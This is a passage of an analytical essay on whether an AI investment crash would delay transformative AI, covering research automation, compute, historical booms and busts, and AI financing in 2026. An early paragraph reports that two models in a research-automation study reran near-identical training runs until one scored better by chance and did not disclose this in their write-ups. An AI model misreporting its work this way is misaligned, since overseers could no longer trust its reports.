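OpenAI's agents are getting better at research quickly but unevenly. OpenAI estimates that they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

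So far, AI models seem much weaker at finding new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave each of two leading models a strong existing training method and 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and asked it to invent a better method. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and neither made this clear in its write-up.

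Two newer models that had probably seen the published method in training still could not fully match it, which suggests that they also have difficulty carrying out ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) similarly concluded from two case studies that agents do well when a computer can check their success, but that much of AI research has no such check. These results concern particular models and tasks, and could soon be out of date.

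Cunningham and colleagues estimated how good AI would have to be at research for progress to accelerate without more compute or people. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They calculated that each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which the index rose by 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated the gain. Progress was therefore not yet sustaining itself, although Cunningham and colleagues expected the gain per point to rise. They published in September, before METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had been.

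Tadepalli is less confident that AI falls short. In Tadepalli's model, AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. It must also do more work per chip, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. On central estimates, the first kind of progress is 3.45 times as fast as it needs to be, but the second is only 1.07 times as fast. Both were fast enough in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The 49% figure is probably too high for judging the effect of a crash, since the model considers only the compute that runs AI researchers, and a shortage of chips for experiments or training could still slow progress.

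### Chips and AI labour together

A second analysis, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, includes experiments. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas, and once Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The analysis uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

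(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

According to this formula, halving research compute slows software progress by about 27%. A developer could make up the loss with 76% more research labour, which might be possible if AI is improving quickly. If research labour doubled while compute stayed fixed, progress would still be 46% faster than before.

However, AI researchers need chips too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year. A company that had to cut its compute would have to run fewer AI researchers or fewer of their experiments, so a crash could reduce both terms in the formula at once. More efficient AI helps to offset this. Tadepalli's main estimate is that the compute needed to answer a fixed set of science questions to a given standard falls about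 threefold each year, not counting improvements in chips. A developer with no new chips could therefore still run more AI researchers every year.

If AI does speed up research, the delay from a crash should be measured against the faster progress that would have happened without it, not against the old trend. Suppose that algorithms account for 46% of progress and do not depend on compute, and that automation doubles their rate of improvement with or without a crash. A two-year freeze in compute then leaves AI only about two months behind the old trend. But the freeze still removes 1.08 years' worth of progress at the old pace, which takes about nine months to make up at the new pace. The crash therefore lengthens the window by about nine months, even though transformative AI arrives almost exactly when the old trend implied.

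### Who expects a short delay, and who a long one?

Some people expect a short delay because they think developers could keep making progress with the chips they already have or will soon receive. Algorithms would keep improving, and AI would do more of the work of improving them. More capable models also earn more revenue, which developers can spend on more compute. A developer that kept improving its products through the slump could therefore start growing again before investors regained confidence. If transformative AI is close, it might arrive before the slump had much effect on the growth of compute.

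Others expect a long delay because AI progress has depended on several kinds of exponential growth, all of which require money. Investment buys chips and attracts people, so a lasting crash would slow both experiments and recruitment. Having less compute can also lead a company to make weaker products and earn less from them, which leaves it less money for compute. They can also cite evidence that AI is not yet good at finding new ideas, and so cannot easily make up for the lost experiments.

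The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much algorithmic progress would survive a long freeze in compute. Developers could help settle this by publishing how their research slowed when chips were scarce, or by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest such an experiment, and also a cheaper version, asking research managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the compute or twice the staff.

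A fall in investment may delay some AI capabilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to speed up its own progress in areas where a computer can check the results, such as software and mathematics, than in work that requires judgement or experience of the world. A crash might then delay AI that is useful to most of the economy more than AI that improves AI. Changing the economy as much as the industrial revolution did would also take enormous numbers of chips to run the models, and a developer without money could not buy them, however good its algorithms were. But the danger might come earlier, from a small number of very capable systems inside one company, and a shortage of chips for the wider economy would not delay those systems.

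For a slump that stops compute growth for two years, a delay of nine months to two years seems a reasonable estimate. The lower figure assumes that algorithms keep improving without new chips and that AI doubles the pace of improvement, while the upper one assumes that algorithmic progress slows as compute growth does. Existing orders or a quick recovery could reduce either figure. Recent evidence favours the lower half of the range, because algorithms now seem to contribute more than they did when Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. Under the break-even rule, a nine-month delay makes up for a 25% cut in safety effort over three years, and a two-year delay makes up for a 67% cut.

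## What happened to technologies when earlier investment booms ended?

The estimate of nine months to two years comes from models of how compute produces progress. Earlier investment booms offer a rougher check, because we know what happened to each technology after its funding fell. British railways, telecoms and AI in 2022 kept growing or improving, but American nuclear power and the AI of the 1980s stalled for decades.

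A technology can progress by reaching more users or through improvements to its best versions, and an investment boom may fund one far more than the other. Investors in the railway boom put almost all their money into new lines rather than better locomotives. For AI safety, improvements to the most advanced systems matter more than wider use.

### British railways after the 1840s

The British railway mania was by many measures the greatest technology mania in history, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles. Parliament had to authorise every new line, and it approved 91 miles in 1843, 4,538 in 1846 and 8 in 1850. Construction took several years, so spending didn't peak until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP and more than twice Britain's military spending. By 1851 the companies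 were adding only about £7 million a year to their capital, less than a fifth of the peak.

Yet the network grew from 3,945 miles in 1847 to 6,621 in 1850 and 10,433 in 1860. Investors had spent so much on the unfinished lines that completing them for a small return was better than abandoning them and getting nothing. Railway revenue tripled between 1847 and 1860, but the new lines were less busy than the old ones, and revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856.

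Promoters had promised shareholders dividends of 10%, but ordinary shares paid an average of 1.83% in 1850, as Odlyzko (2024) reports in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*. Investors avoided those shares for years afterwards but still bought railway bonds, which paid about 5% and almost never defaulted. In the 1860s promoters used bonds, preference shares and very opaque accounting to pay for most of another 5,000 miles of railway. The railways had therefore found a new way to raise large sums about a dozen years after the trough.

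A crash does not prove that a technology has failed. Railway shares collapsed in 1837 after a smaller mania, but within a few years many of the lines begun during that boom were doing well, and people decided that the crash had come too early. According to Odlyzko, this experience contributed to the delusions of the 1840s.

### Telecoms after 2000

The telecom boom began in 1997 and the bust in 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes both to changes in technology and regulation that made forecasts very uncertain and, in the end, very wrong. Companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States. Many investors assumed that internet traffic was growing about tenfold a year.

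Odlyzko, then at AT&T, showed in *Internet growth* that internet traffic roughly doubled each year, except for a short time in 1995 and 1996 when it doubled about every three months. If traffic had doubled every three months throughout, as was popularly claimed, it would have risen 17-million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. That would have been enough to send 500 million people fairly good video around the clock, at a time when most of them had dial-up modems. According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the crash came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic.

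Capital investment then fell by half, the American industry shed more than 180,000 jobs, and telecom research "withered" (Noam 2006, *Fundamental instability*). But long-distance calls, data and mobile traffic all still grew at double-digit rates. American broadband lines rose from 7.1 million at the end of 2000 to 19.9 million two years later. The industry stabilised in 2004.

Users barely noticed the fall in investment, partly because of the spare capacity. Some carriers were using less than 10% of their fibre. Even with traffic doubling every year, they had room for more than three years of growth without better equipment at the ends of their cables. New capacity was also getting cheaper. Noam cites an estimate that the cost of adding long-distance bandwidth fell by 54% a year. At that rate, half the budget bought slightly more than the full budget had a year earlier.

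AI developers would enter a crash with much less spare capacity. In a 2026 talk summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *Video Now Available*, the Harvard economist Shane Greenstein said chip manufacturing, gas generators and data-centre electricians were all in short supply. AI chips are also getting cheaper far more slowly than bandwidth did.

The usage figures are a poor measure of the harm done by the lost research. People in 2003 were using cables and equipment that engineers had designed during the boom, and any inventions that the cuts prevented would have taken years to reach them. The telecoms crash is therefore good evidence that use of a technology can continue after a crash, but weaker evidence that the technology keeps improving.

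An ordinary recession does less harm to a technology that people want. Noam counts 11 recession years in the United States after the Second World War, and the number of telephone lines grew in every one. The number did fall during the Great Depression, but only for three years.

### AI in 2022

Modern AI has already been through one mild downturn. Interest rates rose in 2022, technology shares fell, and private investment in AI dropped by 26.7% to $91.9 billion, its first fall in a decade, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023). Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023) reported drops of 35.5% in the United States and 41.3% in China. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. METR's time-horizon trend continued through the period without a break.

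This is weaker evidence than it looks that AI progress can withstand a slump, because the slump hardly reached the frontier. The figure counts money going into private companies, so it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta spent from their own profits. Ray Perrault, who helped direct the Stanford study, told IEEE Spectrum (2023) that investors were putting less into startups of every kind. Even after the fall, private AI investment was 18 times its 2013 level.

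Total private investment did not recover until 2024, but investors put about eight times as much into generative AI in 2023 as they had the year before. They moved their money towards the kind of AI that was advancing fastest. A future slump could shift money in the same way if investors abandoned weaker companies and kept funding the leaders. It would then slow the average AI company much more than it delayed transformative AI. The downturn did harm safety work, however, because some companies cut their safety and ethics teams.

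### Why the United States stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and none between 1979 and the late 2000s. They finished none of the reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978. But they completed many plants that they had begun earlier, so the collapse in orders did not show in the industry's output for more than a decade. Nuclear power grew from about 4% of the country's electricity in 1973 to about 19% in 1990.

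Demand weakened first. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade, and utilities had ordered plants expecting that to continue. After oil prices jumped in 1973, growth fell to 2% or 3% a year. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned, and they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors.

High interest rates then raised the cost of reactors especially sharply because reactors took so long to build. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion before interest, and the utility borrows the money in equal yearly amounts. If construction takes five years and the interest rate is 6%, the utility owes $1.13 billion when the plant opens. Raising the rate to 12% increases the debt to $1.27 billion, while extending construction to ten years at 6% increases it to $1.32 billion. With both changes, the utility owes $1.75 billion, an increase nearly twice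 the sum of the two separate increases. Part of a high interest rate only makes up for inflation, but a utility still had to find the money years before the plant earned anything.

Regulation was one reason construction took longer. A court ruling in 1971 forced regulators to review environmental effects more thoroughly, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators ordered many changes to half-built plants. But orders had collapsed before the accident, and regulation doesn't explain all the rise in costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers.

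Weak demand probably ended American reactor orders, while interest and construction costs, which regulation increased, prevented a recovery. France kept building reactors throughout this period, so a slump can stop a technology in one country without stopping it everywhere. Similarly, China could continue developing AI if American developers ran short of money.

An unfinished data centre is easier to save than an unfinished reactor. It takes a year or two to build, and the owner can switch on one hall while builders work on the next, whereas a reactor produces nothing until it is complete. But if AI companies move to much larger sites with their own power stations, their projects will become more like reactors, with more money at risk before anything runs.

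### Was there more than one AI winter?

People in the field call a long collapse in funding and interest an "AI winter". Many popular histories count two, the first from 1974 to 1980. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council the justification it wanted for withdrawing money from the country's leading AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. That year the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work with no direct military use.

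In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes that AI had a winter in the 1970s. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Haigh suspects that a few famous laboratories lost funding while AI spread to many other universities. People from the famous laboratories were the most likely to write memoirs and give speeches, so their bad years came to be remembered as the whole field's. Membership measures interest rather than results, however, and AI in the 1970s remained far below what its founders had predicted.

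The second AI winter was real, and it followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying hundreds of hand-written rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how companies rushed to buy these systems in the early 1980s. The computer maker DEC said that its system for configuring orders, together with a related one, saved it more than $40 million a year. Fear of a Japanese computing programme also led to public funding. ARPA, by then called DARPA, launched a Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, according to a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman.

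Customers then found that systems meant to replace experts needed specialist staff to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards numerical supercomputers. From 1995 to 2010, no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

Funding fell in this case largely because the technology had disappointed. More money would have paid for more rules, which were themselves the problem. The crash was mostly evidence that advanced AI was far away, and did little to delay it. AI in 2026 differs because its capabilities are improving faster than they were two years ago.

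Meanwhile, researchers kept working on neural networks, the approach that eventually succeeded, but called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. Computers also kept improving, because offices, scientists and people who played video games were paying for faster chips. In 2012, a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for games won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AI could rely less on other customers today, because it accounts for so much of the demand for the most advanced chips that a crash in the AI market would remove a large part of the money for designing better ones.

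### Do companies do less research in a slump?

Barlevy's *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007) starts from American data in which companies' total research spending rises in booms and falls in recessions. Yet in theory a slump is a good time for research, because a company gives up less by moving people from production to new products when sales are low.

In Barlevy's model, imitation leads companies to concentrate research in booms, even if the economy would benefit from more of it in slumps. An inventor profits from a new idea only until rivals copy it or build on it, so the best time to launch is when customers are spending freely. A lack of credit cannot fully explain the pattern, because research also rose and fell with the economy at companies that seemed able to borrow. The model fits AI well, since a developer's lead over its rivals often lasts only months.

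Access to credit still matters a great deal for research spending in a downturn. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) followed about 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004 and used records of missed payments to identify those short of credit. At firms without credit problems, research took a larger share of investment in bad years. The more trouble a firm had with credit, the more that share fell when sales did. This second pattern appeared only in industries that rely on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security. At the worst-affected firms, the share dropped sharply in recessions and did not rise by as much in recoveries.

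On this evidence, a company such as Google, with large profits from other businesses, might protect its AI research in a slump or even expand it. OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on investors and would be more likely to cut theirs. The French firms recovered slowly, which is also a reason to doubt that AI developers would catch up quickly after a slump and make the delay shorter than it first appeared.

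Technology advanced surprisingly fast during the Great Depression, which is the hardest test of whether progress continues after a boom ends. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), Alexander Field estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, after allowing for changes in labour and capital. That was faster than in the 1920s or in the quarter-century after the war. Manufacturers increased their research staff from about 11,000 people in 1933 to nearly 28,000 in 1940. Field also attributed much of the productivity growth to new government-funded roads.

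*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) covers more industries than Field did and measures workers' skills more carefully. It concludes, contrary to Field, that the 1930s did not have the century's fastest productivity growth. Neither side describes a technological standstill in that decade. But productivity can rise because businesses adopt old inventions, so it is an imperfect measure of research.

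In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation during the Great Depression?* (2014), Nanda and Nicholas compared the patents of companies with research laboratories across counties with different levels of bank distress. Companies in the worst-hit counties produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less often. The damage was greatest in industries that needed a lot of capital. Nationally, the damage was limited because enough research-intensive companies were in counties with less bank distress or needed less capital.

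Frontier AI research needs enormous capital, and only a handful of companies do it. In the 1930s, a laboratory in one county could keep inventing while a laboratory in another closed. If two or three frontier developers lost their funding at once, few could take over their work besides Chinese developers and the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies that build most AI data centres.

### What separates the two groups?

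| Technology | Demand after the crash | What the boom left behind | Time until large-scale investment returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Growing | Lines worth finishing | About 12 years |
| Telecoms | Growing fast | Years of spare capacity | About 4 years |
| AI in 2022 | Growing fast | Training runs under way | About 2 years |
| US nuclear power | Too weak to need new plants | Plants useless until complete | About 30 years |
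| Expert systems | Collapsed | Rules that needed constant upkeep | About 20 years, with a different method |

Demand seems to matter most. Railway and telecom investors badly overestimated it, but it was still growing, and customers paid enough to keep the tracks and cables in use. Electricity demand also grew, but too slowly to justify the reactors on order. Buyers found that expert systems were not worth the cost of maintaining them.

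Half-finished investments in the technologies that stalled also produced nothing useful to sell, but an AI developer that has to stop a training run early or cancel the next one can still sell its existing models.

Five cases can't establish a rule, especially when everyone knows how they ended. The Economist's *A history-lover's guide to the market panic over AI* (2025) reports that Odlyzko himself rejects railways and telecoms as guides to AI, because companies in both industries knew early how they would make money and were wrong only about the amount. In March 2025, he said nobody yet knew what the main uses of generative AI would be. Writing software has since become one obvious use, although Greenstein still thought in 2026 that developers had yet to build most of the applications that would justify the spending.

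Odlyzko prefers to compare AI with the telegraph and electric lighting. American investors first backed arc lamps, which proved too expensive, and shares in the leading company collapsed. Thomas Edison's incandescent bulbs then took over. If a crash ended interest in large language models and a different kind of AI replaced them, the window for safety work might be several years longer, but some of today's safety research would no longer apply.

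### Are AI data centres railways or steel plants?

Optimists about bubbles often cite the economist Carlota Perez. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* summarises her account, in which speculators pay for more infrastructure than is financially wise and the rest of the economy uses it after the crash. Perez does not think this applies to AI data centres. She told Transformer (*What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*) that infrastructure such as railways gives businesses access to more customers, while a data centre is production capacity, like a very expensive steel plant.

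Greenstein gave the same publication more practical reasons for doubt. Companies expect some AI data centres to last only three to five years. Their specialised chips are inefficient at most other work, and many of the sites are far from users, in places where land and power are cheap. One reader objected that the distance would hardly matter for most uses, because a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel between San Francisco and New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer.

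Fibre-optic cable laid around 2000 also proved less useful later than people often assume. Odlyzko told the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, that he had the impression companies never used much of it, because better fibre came along. He said they did use the empty ducts beside it. For AI, the equivalents of the ducts are probably the buildings, grid connections and power plants.

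A data center's building costs less than its hardware. The Technology Policy Institute gives Greenstein's figures for a 150-megawatt site: $2 billion to $4 billion for the building, $5 billion to $15 billion for the hardware, and almost $500 million a year to operate. If the hardware costs $10 billion and lasts four years, the owner has to earn $2.5 billion a year to replace it, five times the operating cost. But after a crash, the owner has already spent the $10 billion and will keep the chips running as long as they bring in more than $500 million a year. The price of compute could therefore fall by about four-fifths without forcing the site to close.

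In the short run, the owners of AI data centres would lose a great deal of money but keep them open, much as railway owners did. But at those prices nobody would order new chips, so the data centres would have to keep running on their old ones.

AI chips would last long enough to get through a short slump. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) cites analysts who give most AI processors a useful life of three to five years. If a developer's stock of chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, more than 90% of it is less than two years old. If each chip lasts four years and the developer stops buying, 100 units of compute become 91 after two years, 70 after three and none after four. In practice, owners would probably keep old chips longer, since they usually replace them because better ones are on sale, and fewer better ones would come out in a long slump.

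A slump like the one in telecoms would be more serious. Suppose a developer that has been buying 70 units a year buys only 35 a year for three years, and retires its chips after four years. It would end up with about 175 units, when it would have had nearly 3,600 on the old trend. If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute, the slump would delay later AI milestones by about two and a half years. Falling chip prices would shorten the delay.

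Not every developer would have to wait that long. Transformer points out that a company with enough money and conviction could buy failed rivals' compute for a small fraction of its original price, and might even speed up its research. The leading developer largely determines when transformative AI arrives, so a crash that bankrupted most of the industry might barely lengthen the window if one well-funded company bought the others' chips.

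## How exposed is today's AI boom, and would governments rescue it?

A company can buy its failed rivals' chips only if it still has money after the crash. Which companies would still have money depends on who is funding the boom and for how long they can continue. The money comes from the hyperscalers' profits, bonds, private lenders and share sales, and chipmakers also finance some of their own customers.

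### Who pays for AI?

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of profits, but they no longer earn enough. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank (ECB) finding that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending, so it can be negative even for a very profitable company that invests enough.

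How much this matters depends on how far a company's spending exceeds what it takes in. A hyperscaler that takes in $150 billion and spends $170 billion on chips and buildings would have to cut that spending by 12% if nobody would lend to it. A developer that takes in $50 billion and spends $100 billion would have to cut its spending by half.

Bonds fill part of the gap. Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of them in 2025, over three times the average of the previous five years, according to *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026). Most corporate bonds pay a fixed rate, so a rise in interest rates makes new borrowing more expensive but doesn't change the interest on existing bonds. The combined interest bill of the five largest builders is still tiny beside their cash flow, at $10 billion a year according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt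 just hit $350bn*.

Higher rates also harm data centres less than they harmed nuclear reactors, because chips wear out so quickly that interest is a small part of their cost. In the earlier example, the owner of $10 billion of hardware needed $2.5 billion a year to replace it. If the owner borrowed the $10 billion, interest would add at most $500 million a year at 5%, or $700 million at 7%. The extra two percentage points therefore raise the total annual cost by about 7%.

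Interest rates have a larger effect on share prices, since people who buy AI shares are mostly paying for profits many years away. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year will pay 46 cents today for a dollar of profit in ten years. If government bonds start paying more and the investor wants 10% instead, that dollar is worth roughly a sixth less today. When a company's share price halves, it must sell twice as many shares to raise the same sum. Its existing owners will resist that, so companies tend to stop selling shares just when an unprofitable developer needs the money.

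Much of the borrowing does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. Typically, a hyperscaler signs a lease on a data centre that another company will own. The owner then uses the promised rent as security to borrow from banks, bond investors or private credit funds, which lend their investors' money directly to companies. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until it starts using the building. Meta similarly kept the debt for Hyperion, its $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, off its books through a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl owned 80%.

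The European Central Bank estimated that eight companies, including Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026 (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies.

An analysis published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing". The analysis, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, describes several ways they could spread trouble. The company that owns a data centre may be unable to renew its loans, private credit funds may become less willing to lend in a slump, and lenders may call in guarantees that a hyperscaler never expected to pay.

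In a paper for an ECB forum, Slok (2026) is more optimistic. Pension funds and insurers are supplying much of the money this time, and unlike bank depositors they can't demand it back overnight. Slok argues that a pension fund with obligations 20 years ahead is a good owner for a data centre that will last 20 years. That seems right for the building, but most of the money goes on hardware that will need replacing long before a 20-year loan is repaid. The ECB includes loans of this kind in its list of similarities with 2008.

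Suppliers' money is probably the least reliable. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in its own customers and backed their data-centre loans. The ECB warned that such deals inflate the revenue investors expect, because the supplier finances some of the demand. Nvidia can afford this while its sales are booming. In November, it told investors it would be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

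It's unclear how far the losses would spread. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate. In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) expressed more concern. It found that euro-area banks had little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but strong links to the funds and other investors that would bear the losses.

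### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On 12 September, after alarming demonstrations of models' hacking abilities, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stronger safety measures and even a slowdown in developing new models. The first fall came when markets opened on Monday, with an index of chip shares down almost 6%, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

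The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, still reached a record in October, but it fell 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters linked the drop to worries about financing and about returns on AI spending, and to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors thought might slow data centre construction.

In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the Nasdaq lost 10%, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. It fell 5.28% on the Friday alone, which wiped out its gains for the year, according to Digital Journal's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Stocks fell despite strong chip sales. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice the figure of a year earlier. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month, and its shares fell 23% over the week.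 The board reinstated him the following Monday. Investors also had a safe alternative, because the American government was paying nearly 5% on ten-year bonds.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq that same week, on 19 November, in the largest share listing ever. The timing was lucky, because a company keeps the money it raises from new shares even if their price later falls. OpenAI has yet to list but may do so next year, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Owners like to sell when prices are high, and Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports the ECB's warning that a wave of large listings can be a sign that a boom is nearly over.

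Prices partly recovered in late November, then fell again. On 4 December the Nasdaq lost 2.37% and closed at 24,187, about 12% below its October record. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter.

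Interest rates, politics and the trouble at Nvidia explain much of the earlier falls, but flat revenue at a leading developer may mean that customers want less AI than investors had assumed. This is the autumn's best reason to doubt that AI will pay for itself soon, though two months at one company is a small sample, and some customers may have gone to Anthropic or Google.

As of early December, the hyperscalers did not seem to have cut their spending plans. In its November review, the ECB cited forecasts that the biggest American technology companies would spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030, and found that the hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. If they hold to those plans, the sell-off has not yet delayed AI.

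The jobs figures are harder to interpret. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding 144,000 in October. Unemployment still fell to 4%, mostly because people left the workforce. Construction was one of the few strong sectors, so there was little sign that builders were abandoning data centres. The official survey of employers covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so it was too early to capture any effect of the worst week.

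Share prices have therefore fallen a long way without producing an AI market crash, which would require a lasting fall in funding as well.

### Who would cut first?

The richest companies might cut first, because they would benefit. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the hyperscalers would stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell, leaving them with far more cash. Amazon's cash flow surged when it stopped expanding its warehouses after the pandemic. Investors apparently agreed, since shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose on the September morning when chip shares fell.

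Neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips usually bought with borrowed money, have less choice. They must repay their loans whether or not anyone rents the chips, so in a slump they would keep running the chips they have and order no more. Oracle, a hyperscaler that has borrowed unusually heavily, is also vulnerable. Its debt reached about 2.5 times its annual sales, and by December its shares had fallen to their lowest in more than three years.

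OpenAI and Anthropic both depend heavily on investors. Anthropic has just sold shares, so a loss of funding would probably affect OpenAI sooner if OpenAI's revenue stayed flat.

Existing commitments would slow all these cuts. The Fed's $3 trillion figure includes leases that have not started, promises to compensate a data centre's owner if the site loses too much value, and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for capacity whether they use it or not. A hyperscaler that has signed a take-or-pay contract saves little by refusing the compute.

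However, a weak company may be unable to keep its promises. American law usually lets a bankrupt company cancel its leases, and the landlord can then recover only part of the rent. A half-built data centre that Microsoft has agreed to lease will probably open, but one built for a neocloud may stand empty unless a stronger company takes over the lease.

A stronger company would probably buy a failed rival's data centre, because that is faster than building one. If five developers have 100 units of compute each and the strongest buys the chips of two that fail, it then has 300 units, although nobody has made any new chips. At the usual growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, reaching 300 units would have taken about 11 months, so the purchase offsets nearly a year in which that one company could buy no new chips.

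Such a takeover could also make safety agreements easier, because three developers can agree on a limit to AI capabilities and check on each other more easily than five can. But if the buyer ends up far ahead of the others, it may see little reason to agree to anything.

### Would cheap chips speed up research?

The chips that nobody bought would go to the rental market. The price of compute could fall by about four-fifths before a typical site closed. At that price, a research group with the same budget could rent five times as much compute. By Tadepalli's formula, it would then make software progress about twice as fast as before, or about 40% faster than before if it had also lost half its staff.

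This can't be true of everyone at once, because a crash does not add to the world's stock of chips. Research as a whole speeds up only if it gets chips that were previously used for other work, such as answering customers' questions. If the crash comes from weak demand, many chips will be idle and researchers can get them cheaply. If it comes from a shortage of credit while customers are still waiting for compute, the price of compute will hardly fall and researchers will gain little.

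Cheap compute could also change what researchers work on. During a boom, much of the money goes into training larger models, because developers can be fairly sure that these will be better. After a crash, few companies could pay for a much larger training run, but many groups could afford thousands of small experiments on second-hand chips. More of them might look for entirely new methods. A small group with modest hardware can sometimes make an important discovery, as the 2012 image contest showed.

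A discovery like that would bring transformative AI closer, and developers would use it on a much larger scale once investors returned. Some safety techniques designed for today's models might not work on the new ones. But academics and nonprofits that study safety are also short of compute, and they could rent far more of it at these prices. The net effect on safety depends on whether they still have money to spend.

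### The case for a rescue

Supporters of a rescue can argue that the American economy now relies on AI investment. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, the economy would not be growing without it and might be in recession. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that AI investment accounted for a substantial share of growth.

This is a good reason to support the economy in a crash, but a weaker one to support AI companies. A government can replace lost investment by cutting taxes or building roads. The Fed could also cut interest rates, although in early December investors saw a 95% chance that it would raise them that month.

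National security is another argument for a rescue. In November 2025 Garland Barr, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to add large AI data centres to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries that the country's defence needs. The bill has made no progress since, according to congress.wiki's *Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act*. Even if AI is vital to defence, the government does not need to save every developer, because another American company can buy a bankrupt developer's chips and models and hire its staff. But politicians who fear that any pause would let China catch up may not want to wait for a bankruptcy court.

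### The case against

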